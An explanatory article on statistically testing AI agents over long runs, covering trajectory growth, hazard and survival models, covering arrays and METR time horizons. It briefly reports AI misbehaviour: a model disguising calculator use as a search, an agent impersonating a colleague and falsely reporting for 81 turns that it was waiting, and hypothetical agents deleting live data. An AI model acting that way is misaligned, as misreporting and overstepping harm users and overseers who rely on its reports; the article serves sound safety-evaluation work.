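# Testing AI agents over long runs: how possible trajectories multiply and how many samples it takes to find rare failures

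## What is a trajectory, and what does testing one involve?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running a command or querying a database, and choosing each new action based on earlier results. To test an agent over a long run, a tester lets it take many actions and then checks whether it did something it should not have, such as deleting the wrong data. This is harder than testing a single answer because a run can unfold in a very large number of ways, some failures appear only late or after particular earlier events, and a tester can do only a limited number of runs. Medical statisticians and engineers developed much of the mathematics for this kind of testing before language models existed, to study deaths and breakdowns.

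### The agent loop

The model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives the prompt as tokens (whole numbers that stand for fragments of text) and generates more tokens. If these contain a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. Testing an agent therefore always means testing the model and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

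Suppose a user asks a coding agent to remove duplicate customer records from a test database. The agent lists the project's files, then opens a configuration file that holds the addresses of both the test copy and the live database the business runs on. It counts the duplicates, issues a command to delete them, and tells the user the job is done. If the delete command went to the live database, the run is a failure.

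| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | What the agent acts on | The files and both databases |
| Step | One model action together with the response it gets | The counting query and the number that comes back |
| Turn | One exchange in a conversation | The user's request and the agent's closing message |
| State | Everything that affects what happens next: the agent's context and memory, and the environment | The text so far, plus every row in both databases |
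| Prefix | The part of a trajectory up to some intermediate point | Everything before the delete command |
| Trajectory | The full sequence of model outputs, user messages and environment responses in one run | Everything from the request to the closing message |
| Judge | The rule, program or model that decides whether a trajectory counts as a failure | A script that compares the live database before and after |

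Writers use these terms differently, especially "turn". Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's final reply as one turn, which can contain hundreds of tool calls. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a paper on training agents, counts each action and its observation as a turn. A fifty-turn test may therefore involve fifty steps or thousands.

The agent never sees the whole state. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formal model, in which the underlying state is hidden and the agent acts on its history of observations and actions. Two runs with identical text in the context can be in different states if a colleague has meanwhile changed the live database. The context can also lose information. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items. An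 early mistake may then drop out of the context while its effects stay in the database.

The choice of what to judge matters just as much. Anthropic separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may end with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A check of the final state alone would pass an agent that deleted the live records and then restored them from a backup. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes completing a task from completing it within policy, which requires that the agent had authority for every action.

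### Why two runs of the same task differ

Variation enters through the user's input, the model's sampling and the environment's responses. The probability of one particular trajectory is a product with factors for each:

P(trajectory) = P(task) × P(action 1 | context) × P(response 1 | state, action 1) × P(action 2 | context) × …

In a conversation, the user's later messages add further factors. The model supplies only the action factors. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) treats the environment as deterministic once the agent has made its tool calls, which sets every response factor to 1. That assumption is reasonable for a local test database but less so for a live website.

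A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories by running three models in two harnesses, ten times per setting, on 500 software-repair tasks. At temperature 0, the share of tasks solved still varied from run to run, with standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points in several set-ups. Rounding in the arithmetic and the way servers batch requests can change a token, and every later token depends on it. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same 93 tokens and then a slightly different phrase. One run then searched a single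 file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole directory and solved the task.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists slow responses, rate limits and tool errors from the environment among the causes of inconsistent results. Resetting the environment does not remove all the variation. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on real business software, returns the environment to an identical state before each run, yet three runs of one model on one task scored between 0 and 0.679. The paper concludes that the environment cannot be the cause. The reset rules out data left over from earlier runs, but perhaps not differences in timing during the run.

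Language models used as judges also vary in their scoring. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images, reports that when a judge scored the same trajectories three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for two agents. Three full reruns of the agents gave 1.21 and 0.70, so the judge's scoring varied about as much as the full reruns did. A judge's errors matter far more when failures are rare. If a failure occurs once in a million runs and the judge wrongly flags one run in a thousand, it will raise about a thousand false alarms for each real failure.

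### What a failure probability refers to

To interpret a claim that an agent fails once in ten thousand runs, one needs to know what was allowed to vary between runs. Lin and colleagues fix the model, the decoding strategy (how the software picks tokens), the prompt, the environment and the judge, so the only randomness comes from sampling tokens. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) instead always take the most likely token and vary the prompt, drawing prompts from a distribution they construct with the help of a second model. Their probabilities therefore depend on both the tested model and that distribution, and they warn against reading them as rates in real use.

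The two kinds of number can differ enormously for the same agent. Suppose one request in a thousand mentions both databases, and the agent deletes live data in one in a thousand of those runs and never in any others. The failure probability is then one in a thousand for requests that mention both databases, but one in a million across all requests. A failure probability for an agent must therefore come with a description of the requests it covers and the number of steps a run may last.

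*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method used at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, kept each one up to some user message and had the new model write the next response. They used the rate of misbehaviour among these responses as the forecast. Most forecasts were fairly close, but the researchers expected 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search, and the rate after the release of GPT-5.4 was 35.2. They attribute their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which it was meant to match. They calculate that with a perfect environment the worst remaining error would have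 been a factor of about 2.5. Because the rates are per response, they do not directly measure the chance that a whole conversation contains a failure.

### Finding a failure and estimating how often it happens

Testers have two aims that are easy to confuse. One is to find a witness, a concrete trajectory that ends in a failure, which engineers can use to find the cause and check whether a fix works. The other is to estimate the probability of the failure, so that whoever decides on a release can weigh the risk.

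A single example of a failure is not enough to estimate how often it occurs. Red-teamers deliberately search for inputs that make a model fail, so their inputs are more likely to cause failures than those in ordinary use. Eshra and colleagues observe that this shows where and how a model fails, but that the results can no longer be interpreted as probabilities. If a tester tries ten thousand specially chosen requests and the database agent deletes live data once, the tester has learned that this can happen, but the rate in ordinary use could still be one in a hundred or one in a billion.

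Computing the probability of a witness, a single known failing trajectory, does little to help estimate the overall failure probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all failing trajectories. The witness gives a lower bound on that sum, but usually one too small to be useful, because any single long trajectory's probability is a product of many factors and so is extremely small. Lin and colleagues partly combine finding failures with estimating their probability. They systematically search the trajectories above a chosen likelihood threshold and report what share of those trajectories' total probability is safe. This score would miss a failure spread over many trajectories that are each too unlikely to meet the threshold.

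A tester can estimate how rare a failure is without finding an example of it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the work by Williams and colleagues, puts the method's limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. It adds that a million-sample run is unlikely to contain a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10 percent. A tester who did not see it would have good evidence that the failure is rare but would not know what it looks like.

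When failures are common, repeated runs are enough both to find them and to estimate their rates. The two aims conflict when failures are rare, and the OpenAI team then uses an automated audit to look for new kinds of misbehaviour and a separate measurement with fixed graders to estimate the rate of each. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. The team later underestimated the rate of the same behaviour in GPT-5.4 by a factor of 21.

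An intermediate aim is to sample failures in proportion to their probability under the model, so that the sample shows what a typical failure looks like rather than whichever one a search finds first. *PosteriorBench* (2026) tests methods for doing this. Such a sample doesn't show how often failures occur, which has to be estimated separately.

### Hazard and survival

A single failure probability for the whole run doesn't show when the failure happens. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, uses the hazard, which is the probability of failing at a particular step given no earlier failure. Suresh, Severn and Ghosh (2022), in *Survival prediction models*, define it the same way for patients, using time intervals instead of steps.

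To get through T steps, a run must survive the first, then survive the second given that it survived the first, and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of doing all of this is the product of the separate conditional chances. Writing h(t) for the hazard at step t and S(T) for the probability of surviving T steps:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

The probability of a failure within the first T steps is 1 − S(T). Suppose the database agent's hazard is zero at the first two steps, 0.1 percent at the third, where the agent occasionally skips the count and deletes immediately, and 2 percent at the fourth. Then S(4) = 0.999 × 0.98 ≈ 0.979, so about 2.1 percent of runs fail by the fourth step.

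The formula holds even when steps depend on one another, because each hazard is conditional on surviving the earlier steps. But h(t) is an average over all the prefixes that reach step t. The 2 percent could mean that one run in twenty has connected to the live database and faces a 40 percent hazard, while the others face none. The product simplifies to (1 − h)^T only if risk is memoryless, meaning that the hazard is the same at every step whatever happened earlier.

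*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applies this to 84,540 runs with eight language models. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the run. Taking the smaller reward counted as the failure, and it happened in 14,025 runs. Statisticians call the remaining runs right-censored because they reached the end of the test without a failure, so whether they would have failed later is unknown. The paper's regression gives each step its own baseline hazard, so it does not assume that the hazard is constant. The task is artificial, and the paper acknowledges that it is not a stand-in for real deployment, but this way of counting failed and censored runs works for any agent test that records the step of the first failure.

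### Why one in a million matters

A failure probability of one in a million per run is negligible for most purposes if an agent runs a hundred times a year. At the same probability, a system that runs a million times a day will fail once a day on average. The chance of at least one failure is about 63 percent on a given day and exceeds 99.9 percent over a week. A test of a thousand runs has about a one in a thousand chance of detecting the problem.

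That mismatch is the starting point of Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, who note that evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries while deployed language models process billions a day. If query i produces the failure with probability p(i), the chance of at least one failure among n queries is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(n))

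This has the same form as the survival formula, with runs in place of steps, but here the runs must be independent of one another. The total risk can become large even when the risk from each query is small. Whether that matters depends on the harm, since a clumsy reply once a day hardly matters but deleting a customer database even once may be unacceptable.

### What makes a run long

A run's length has no single unit, and Wang and colleagues list loop iterations, tool calls, tokens, elapsed time and the number of changes the run makes to outside systems. They describe an agent in a simulated software company that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and comprised 98 actions, but the damage came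 from its only two outside changes, the new name and the misdirected message. A hazard averaged over all 98 actions would have hidden how concentrated the risk was.

Other tests are long in different ways. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, allows up to eight hours of clock time. Researchers also measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need, which indicates how demanding a task is but does not determine the number of steps. An agent may finish a day's human work in minutes, or take eighty operations on a job that needed twenty because its early attempts failed. A hazard per step can therefore be converted to a hazard per hour, or per day of human work, only if one knows how many steps each contains.

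## How fast does the number of possible trajectories grow?

If an agent has b options at each step, it can take the first step in b ways. It can follow each of those with any of b second steps, which makes b × b two-step trajectories, and every further step multiplies the number by b again. After T steps:

number of trajectories = b × b × … × b = b^T

An agent that chooses among three options at each of 50 steps has 3^50, or about 7 × 10^23, possible trajectories. Running all of them at a million per second would take about 23 billion years. Doubling the length of the run squares the number of trajectories. If the number of options varies from step to step, the count is the product of those numbers, and it still grows exponentially with the length of the run as long as a steady share of the steps offers more than one option.

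The numbers are larger still if one counts tokens instead of steps. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Ten tokens make a short sentence, and there are 50,257^10, or about 10^47, possible sequences of that length. For a run of 10,000 tokens, there are about 10^47,012.

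Users and environments add branches of their own. Suppose the database agent picks one of three commands at each of 20 steps, which allows 3^20 (about 3.5 billion) sequences of commands. If every command can either succeed or time out, each step has six possible outcomes, and the count rises about a millionfold to 6^20. If the user also writes four messages during the run, each time choosing among five, the count goes up by another factor of 5^4 = 625. In general, with a actions and e responses at each of T steps, and u possible messages at each of k turns, there are

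(a × e)^T × u^k

trajectories. A deterministic environment has e = 1 and adds nothing. On a live website e can be enormous, because any change to the text of a page is a different response. Many such differences are irrelevant to the outcome, and model checkers save a great deal of work by merging equivalent states.

### Counting only what the model is likely to write

Nearly all of the 10^47,012 sequences are gibberish that no model would produce in practice. A more useful count weights the options by their probability, using entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. If the possible next tokens have probabilities p(1), p(2) and so on, the entropy in bits is

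H = −[p(1) × log₂ p(1) + p(2) × log₂ p(2) + …]

The entropy is 1 bit when two tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain. If the two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.47 bits. A choice with entropy H is as uncertain as a choice among 2^H equally likely options, so 2^H is an effective number of options.

The entropy of a sequence is the sum of its tokens' entropies, each averaged over the prefixes that can precede that token. At 0.5 bits per token, a run of 10,000 tokens has 5,000 bits of entropy, so there are about 2^5000 (10^1505) typical sequences. This is a tiny fraction of all possible sequences of that length, but still far too many to run.

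Half a bit per token is only an illustrative value. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of options per token. On science and mathematics questions, it was between 1.23 and 1.31 for instruction-tuned and reasoning models built on Llama 3, or 0.30 to 0.39 bits per token. Agents trained for a narrow job can be far more predictable. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) shows one run of a web-browsing agent in which the average entropy was about 0.04 bits per token at the first turn and 0.01 at the last. Even at 0.01 bits per token, 10,000 tokens would allow 2^100 typical sequences, or about 10^30.

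An average also doesn't show where the branching happens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B solve competition mathematics problems and recorded the entropy at more than a million tokens. It was below 0.01 at just over half of them and above 0.672 at a fifth. (Such work usually measures entropy in natural-logarithm units, in which a fair coin toss has 0.693.) The high values tended to fall on words such as "however" or "suppose", where the reasoning could change direction, and the low ones on word endings and fragments of code.

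In agents, the start of an action seems to be such a fork. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) reports that entropy tends to spike where an action begins and decline within it. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and that search results cause more uncertainty than Python output. But Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AlphaDiana* that entropy often falls after tool feedback, both in runs that end with a right answer and in runs that end with a wrong one, so a predictable run is not necessarily correct.

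The branching factor can rise again when something unexpected happens. Yang, Li and Holtzman gave models a task and a partial plan, followed by a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the message invalidated part of the plan than when it reported progress as expected, although the effect was smaller in heavily tuned models. A tester who samples only runs that go as planned may therefore underestimate how many ways an agent can continue after something goes wrong. The number of possible trajectories also depends on run length, which varies because the model chooses when to stop. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) therefore defines a measure that combines the uncertainty at each token with the variation in length.

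### Why every long trajectory is improbable

A long trajectory's probability is tiny because it is a product of many factors, and entropy gives its approximate size. *A visual introduction to information theory* (2022) covers the simplest case, in which all N draws are independent and have the same entropy H. A long sequence then almost always has a probability of about 2^(−NH). The probabilities of these typical sequences sum to nearly 1, so there are about 2^(NH) of them.

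The tokens a language model generates are not independent, but *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) proves a version of the result that allows for this. Over a long output, the average negative log probability per token is almost always close to the average entropy of the distributions from which the model drew the tokens. That average entropy can differ from one output to another, so 2^5000 is only a guide to the scale.

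An ordinary, successful run of 10,000 tokens at half a bit per token thus has a probability of about 2^(−5000), so a low probability doesn't mean that anything unusual happened. Ordinary runs fall below any fixed threshold once they are long enough, and a tree search with a likelihood cut-off has to allow for this.

The most probable sequence is not a typical one either. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time, the most likely sequence of 10,000 tosses is all heads, with a probability of about 10^(−458). A particular sequence with 1,000 tails has a probability of about 10^(−1412), but there are so many sequences with roughly 1,000 tails that practically every trial produces one of them, and nobody will ever see all heads. Testing at temperature 0 has a similar drawback, because always taking the most likely token can produce a trajectory that ordinary sampling would almost never produce.

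A failure can be fairly common even though each trajectory that leads to it is extremely unlikely. Suppose an agent has 2^5000 equally likely trajectories and 2^4990 of them end in deleted data. Each of these failing trajectories has a probability of 2^(−5000), but their combined probability is 2^(−10), so about one run in a thousand fails.

### What the count does to three kinds of testing

Exponential growth rules out checking every trajectory by running it. A proof that no trajectory fails must still cover all of them, including the very unlikely ones, so it has to handle many at once.

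The number of runs needed to see every kind of behaviour depends on how many kinds the tester distinguishes and how rare they are. If there are 100 equally likely kinds, it takes about 520 random runs on average to see them all. If one kind occurs once in a million runs, seeing it takes a million runs on average. The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a complete list of kinds. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) measured how much of the unsafe tool use exposed by newly generated tests falls outside rules derived from existing safety benchmarks, using a pool of 1,000 test cases for each environment. The uncovered share rose with the number of tests and then levelled off, at a value that depended on the environment. This plateau may mean that few kinds remain unseen, or only that this way of generating tests has stopped producing new ones.

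Estimating a failure probability does not depend on the number of trajectories at all. The tester runs the agent n times and divides the number of failures by n. Whatever happens inside a run, it contributes a single yes or no, and "yes" has probability p. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the size of the space appears nowhere in it. The same is true of a formula used in statistical model checking, in which engineers estimate from sampled runs how likely a system is to satisfy a stated property. As *Formal Verification of Probabilistic SystemC Models with Statistical Model Checking* (2017) explains, an estimate will lie within δ of the true probability with confidence 1 − α if the number of runs is at least

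n = ln(2/α) / (2δ²)

Estimating a probability to within one percentage point with 95 percent confidence takes 18,445 runs, however many trajectories are possible. *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties* (Daca, Henzinger and colleagues, 2015) compares this to an opinion poll, whose precision depends on how many people the pollster asks, not on the size of the country.

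The number of runs needed to find a failure depends on p, the probability that a run fails. A margin of one percentage point is useless for a failure that occurs once in a million runs. Yang, Mittal and colleagues note that a tester can expect one failure per 1/p ordinary runs, so seeing this one would take a million runs on average, whether the agent has 2^100 typical trajectories or 2^5000. Sampling avoids the exponential count only because it estimates p instead of adding up every failing trajectory.

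The estimate also applies only to runs of the length tested. Daca and colleagues describe a system that moves back and forth between two states and appears to be trapped there. It could still have an exit that no run has taken. However low the probability of taking that exit at each step, the system would eventually take it given unlimited time. In their example, this exit raises the probability of ever reaching a certain state from 0.5 to 1.

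### Covering combinations instead of whole sequences

Testers of ordinary software faced exponential counts long before language models. One of their solutions was to cover all small combinations of conditions. Suppose a test of the database agent has twenty yes/no settings, such as whether the agent may write to the live database and whether the connection is slow. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways to set them all. But if a failure needs only two settings to have particular values, the tests only have to include all four combinations of values for every pair of settings. Such a set of tests is called a covering array of strength 2. An array of strength t covers every combination of values for each group of t settings.

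Eight tests are enough for the twenty settings. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, give the exact minimum for k yes/no settings, which is the smallest n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

Here C(m, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from m, and ⌈n/2⌉ is n/2 rounded up. Seven tests can handle at most C(6, 4) = 15 settings and eight can handle C(7, 4) = 35, so twenty settings require a minimum of eight tests.

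In the first of the eight tests, every setting is "no". Across the other seven, each setting is "yes" four times, and no two settings have the same pattern. Any two settings then appear in all four combinations of "yes" and "no". Both are "no" in the first test. Both are "yes" in at least one other test, because two groups of four cannot fit into seven tests without overlapping. And because their patterns differ but have the same number of "yes" values, each setting is "yes" at least once while the other is "no".

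The number of tests needed to cover every combination of values in every group of a fixed number of settings grows only with the logarithm of the total number of settings. It rises steeply with the size of the groups, called the strength, and with the number of values per setting. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs of ten values each, which has 10^20 combinations. One tool covered all pairs in 180 tests, but covering all groups of four may take around 20,000.

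Whether testing all pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to trigger real faults. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. In recalls of medical devices, tests of all pairs could have detected 97 percent of the flaws, and the most complex flaw required four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 percent of the failures. In the planning software of a NASA spacecraft, tests of all pairs exposed only about half of the bugs in two components. Across all the software reviewed, no known failure needed more than six conditions.

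The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has built testing guidance on these findings. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but warns that finding every defect is not guaranteed. The evidence is incomplete, because only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions, and a fault that needs ten conditions is less likely to be noticed and diagnosed.

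This evidence is also about conventional programs. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests deep-learning systems, states as an assumption of its method that a few interacting factors cause most failures. Agents can also behave differently from one run to the next by chance. If a pair of settings makes an agent fail in one run out of ten, a single run has a 90 percent chance of missing the failure, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 percent. Each of the eight tests therefore needs many runs.

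The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the situation into factors. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, gives an example. If the altered image and the altered text are the only two factors, covering all pairs means testing every image with every text. If the tester instead treats the type and severity of each alteration as separate factors, fewer tests can cover all pairs, but they no longer include every image with every text.

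### Covering the order of events

Settings are fixed before a run starts, but many failures in long runs depend on the order of events. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo warned that their approach may be less effective for software that depends on sequences of events. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) adapted the approach to such software by introducing the sequence covering array, a set of tests that together include any t events in every possible order, possibly with other events in between.

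Take four events that a tester could trigger while the database agent works: (a) the user changes the request, (b) the connection drops, (c) a colleague edits the configuration file and (d) the harness shortens the context. They can occur in 24 orders, but six tests put any three of them in every possible order:

adbc, bacd, bdca, cabd, cdba, dacb

Two tests are enough to cover both orders of every pair of events, one with the events in any order and one with that order reversed. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but the paper's algorithm covers every order of any three events in 14 tests and of any four in 72. It generates many random orders, keeps the one that covers the most new cases, adds its reverse, and repeats. The number of tests again grows only logarithmically with the number of events.

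The researchers used the method on a real system in which operators connected several devices to a laptop by hand. Its eight steps could be ordered in 40,320 ways, of which about 7,000 were valid and distinct. Tests that covered the orders of three events revealed several errors that no ordering of just two events could explain. However, the testers had to rearrange half of the twelve generated tests, which could not be run because the scan came before the step that opened the scanning application.

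This difficulty is greater with an agent because it chooses the order of its own actions. A tester can decide when the connection drops, but would have to interfere in the run to make the agent count the duplicates before deleting them. The arrays also assume that each event happens exactly once, while an agent may retry a command many times.

The main limit is that the failure must depend on a few events the tester has already named. An array covers every order of the events on its list and guarantees nothing about other events. The agent described earlier renamed its own chat account to "Alex Turner", which hardly any tester would have listed.

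## How does a small risk at each step add up, and does it stay constant?

An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time is more likely than not to have failed by its 69th step. If the hazard is the same number h at every step, the survival formula simplifies to

S(T) = (1 − h)^T

With h = 0.01, S(68) is 0.505 and S(69) is 0.4998. The number of steps after which half of all runs have failed is the half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay. Setting S(T) to one half and taking logarithms gives

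half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h) ≈ 0.693 / h

| Reliability per step | Half-life in steps | Chance of surviving 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 99% |

Each additional nine of reliability multiplies the half-life by about ten.

When failures are rare, the total risk over a run is close to the sum of the hazards at each step, because so few runs fail early that nearly all of them face every step. For example, a hazard of one in a million per step adds up to about one in a thousand over 1,000 steps. The sum is still a good approximation if the hazard varies, but some steps are then more dangerous than others, and a tester may not be able to extrapolate from short runs to long ones.

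### What "memoryless" means for a run that has survived

If S(t) is the chance that a run survives t steps, a run that has survived T steps will survive another s with probability S(T + s) / S(T). If the hazard is a constant h per step, this equals (1 − h)^s, which does not depend on T, so past safe steps make failure neither more nor less likely. For example, an agent that is 99 percent reliable per step has about a 50 percent chance of getting through its first 69 steps, and if it does, it has the same chance of getting through the next 69.

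If the chance of failure at each step, h, were constant, long test runs would have no special value. We would learn as much about h from a thousand runs of ten steps as from a hundred runs of a hundred steps, as long as few of them fail. If h rises late in a run, short tests miss the steps where failure is most likely.

All this assumes that the tester knows the hazard h. If the tester knows only that h is either 10 percent or 0.1 percent, fifty safe steps are strong evidence for the lower value. The tester should then expect fewer failures than at the start, even though the hazard never changed. Similarly, in data from many different tasks, a falling failure rate doesn't necessarily mean that the hazard fell within any task.

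### METR's time horizon

Much of the debate about agents' hazards uses data from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person, mostly by timing people on it. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time t:

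S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

Here β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and T50 is the 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, at which the predicted success rate is one half. Statisticians call this curve log-logistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

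Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could already do most of the tasks. METR (2026) had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. In November it published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones.

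The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

### Do agents have a half-life?

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. T50 would then be the agent's half-life, measured in human working time. Ord reasoned that a long task consists of many subtasks, all of which the agent must complete. Under this model, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 percent chance of completing two days' work.

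Under the proposal, a single number predicts success at every task length, and doubling the length squares the probability of success. The horizon for 80 percent success should be 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5)). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's figures were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. The 99 percent horizon should be 1/69 of the 50 percent horizon, so an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours would reach 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes.

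Ord compared the exponential curve with METR's by eye and found that it fitted about as well with one fewer parameter, but did no formal test. People's success rates did not follow the exponential curve. They succeeded on about half of the 1.5-hour tasks, so a constant hazard would leave 6 percent at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the graph might combine results from people of different ability.

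### A hazard that seems to fall

Gus Hamilton then fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard model in survival analysis that allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = exp(−(t / s)^k)

The scale s stretches the curve, and the shape k determines how the hazard changes with t. The hazard is proportional to t^(k − 1), so it is constant if k = 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. At k = 0.6, it drops by about a quarter each time t doubles. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

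These differences matter most far from the 50 percent horizon. The table shows the success rates each shape implies if that horizon is one hour.

| Shape k | 6-minute task | 1-hour task | 2-hour task | 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 93% | 50% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 50% | 35% | 9% |
| 0.37 | 74% | 50% | 41% | 22% |

With a lower shape parameter k, the agent succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones. The 99 percent horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time, shrinks from 52 seconds at k = 1 to 3 seconds at k = 0.6.

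In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard because of these estimates. An extra parameter can't make the best fit worse, so Ord put more weight on k being significantly below 1 for every AI model. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but it fell at a similar rate.

Ord remained cautious about estimates at high reliability. METR's log-logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the Weibull curve's 99 percent horizon is only one-twentieth as long. The curves nearly match at the success rates where METR has most of its data, but they diverge at the higher rates many users would need.

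### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

The average hazard can fall from step to step even if no individual run becomes safer. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a hazard of 10 percent at every step and the other half have a hazard of 0.1 percent. The average hazard at the first step is about 5 percent. Runs on the dangerous tasks soon fail, so a growing share of the remaining runs are on the safer tasks, and the average hazard falls toward 0.1 percent.

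| Steps survived | Share of surviving runs on dangerous tasks | Average hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.05% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.2% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.15% |

The average hazard has fallen by a factor of 33 even though no task's hazard has changed. Demographers have long seen this effect in mortality statistics, because the frailest people die first. Ord acknowledged in a footnote to his 2025 paper that the effect could also change the curves for agents.

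A run on a dangerous task that happens to reach step 51 still has a 10 percent chance of failing there, so the steps after the fiftieth need testing even though the average risk at those steps is low.

METR's tasks do differ in this way. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every one of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only 1 time in 32.

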